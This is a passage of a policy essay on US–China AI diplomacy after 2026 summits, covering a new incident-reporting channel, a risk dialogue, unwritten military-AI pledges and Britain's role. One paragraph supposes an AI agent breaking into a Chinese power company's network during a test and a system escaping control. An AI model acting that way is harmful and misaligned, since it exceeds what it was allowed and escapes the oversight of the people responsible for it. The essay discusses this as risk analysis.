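The day after the Council meeting, Trump hosted Xi at the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Trump had already posted that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control.

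The White House then published a fact sheet on what Trump and Xi had agreed. According to the fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

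In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to prepared remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that, seven weeks after the announcement, he did not say whether the channel was working.

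Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, also in The Straits Times, reports pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

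Bessent later told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an agreement would go well beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an unwritten agreement that one side describes on television is easy to deny or reinterpret.

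| Subject | Best evidence that the two sides agreed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Whether it will lead to any action |
| Channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, September | What counts as an incident, and whether the channel works |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, which calls it an expectation | Whether China has agreed, and what companies would have to share |
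| Coordination on safety and human control | Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting | What either side will do differently |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's remarks to CNBC | Which decisions, and whether China would confirm it |

Nothing in the table limits how capable a system either country may build, or how quickly.

### Why a warning takes less trust than a limit

Suppose that a limit on AI development is worth 20 to each side if both keep it, and that a side loses 50 if it keeps the limit while the other cheats. A government should then accept the limit only if it is more than about 71% sure that the other side will comply. Suppose that a channel for sharing warnings about AI incidents is also worth 20 to each side if both use it honestly, but that a side loses only 1 if the other doesn't. A government then needs to be only about 5% sure. These numbers are invented,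 but the channel does require less trust than the limit, because a country that sends a warning and gets none in return has not fallen behind in AI development.

A government can gain by warning a rival even if the rival never warns it back. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, the United States would want China to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. China would have the same interest if one of its own systems escaped.

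The channel could still fail. A government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident, so the other side would need evidence that it was one. The other side may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. And a government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal suggests it would be unwise to rely on companies to report promptly unless the law requires it.

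Governments can also cooperate in this way during an arms race, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963.

### Did the argument change anything?

If the shared danger had changed a government's behaviour, we would expect that government to have made a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made. There is little evidence that the United States has done so. Trump opposed global rules at the UN in September, and at the APEC summit in November he again rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The main change is the incident channel, which requires little sacrifice.

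The summer's incidents explain much of the reason for the channel but not all of it, since American and Chinese officials held a first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, long before the incidents. Before the White House summit, officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, and the attack on Hugging Face had just shown why they might need to. A government can want such a channel without believing that AI could kill everyone, because an attack on its own hospitals or power stations would be bad enough.

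Both leaders also had trade reasons to announce something. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dialogue on AI is easier to offer than access to advanced chips. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought China mainly needed to stop the escalation of new American export controls. If such concerns were the motive, the promises to cooperate on AI may have had more to do with the wider relationship than with safety.

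Rivalry between the United States and China explains what the two countries' leaders left out. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Such controls could have a safety purpose, because slowing a rival may reduce the danger it creates. But if safety were the main purpose, one might expect the United States to offer easier access in return for inspections or limits. Neither government has publicly proposed that exchange.

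Britain is a better case for the argument's influence. It was concerned about AI before the attack on Hugging Face, having hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023. A week before the attack, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, was preparing to call for international guardrails, as The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) reports. In November, after hearing from the government's AI Security Institute and company leaders about systems that might improve themselves, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He was also responding to an ordinary national problem. Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, probably with the help of AI, and much of the £500 million in new spending was for cyber defences at home.

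Britain would also give up little by accepting limits, because American companies own most of the leading developers. It would gain diplomatic standing if its compact succeeded. So even Britain's support fits the pattern that the argument has mainly persuaded governments that would give up little by following it. The G20 negotiations in 2027 could be a harder test if Britain asks the United States and China to let independent experts inspect their most capable systems before release.
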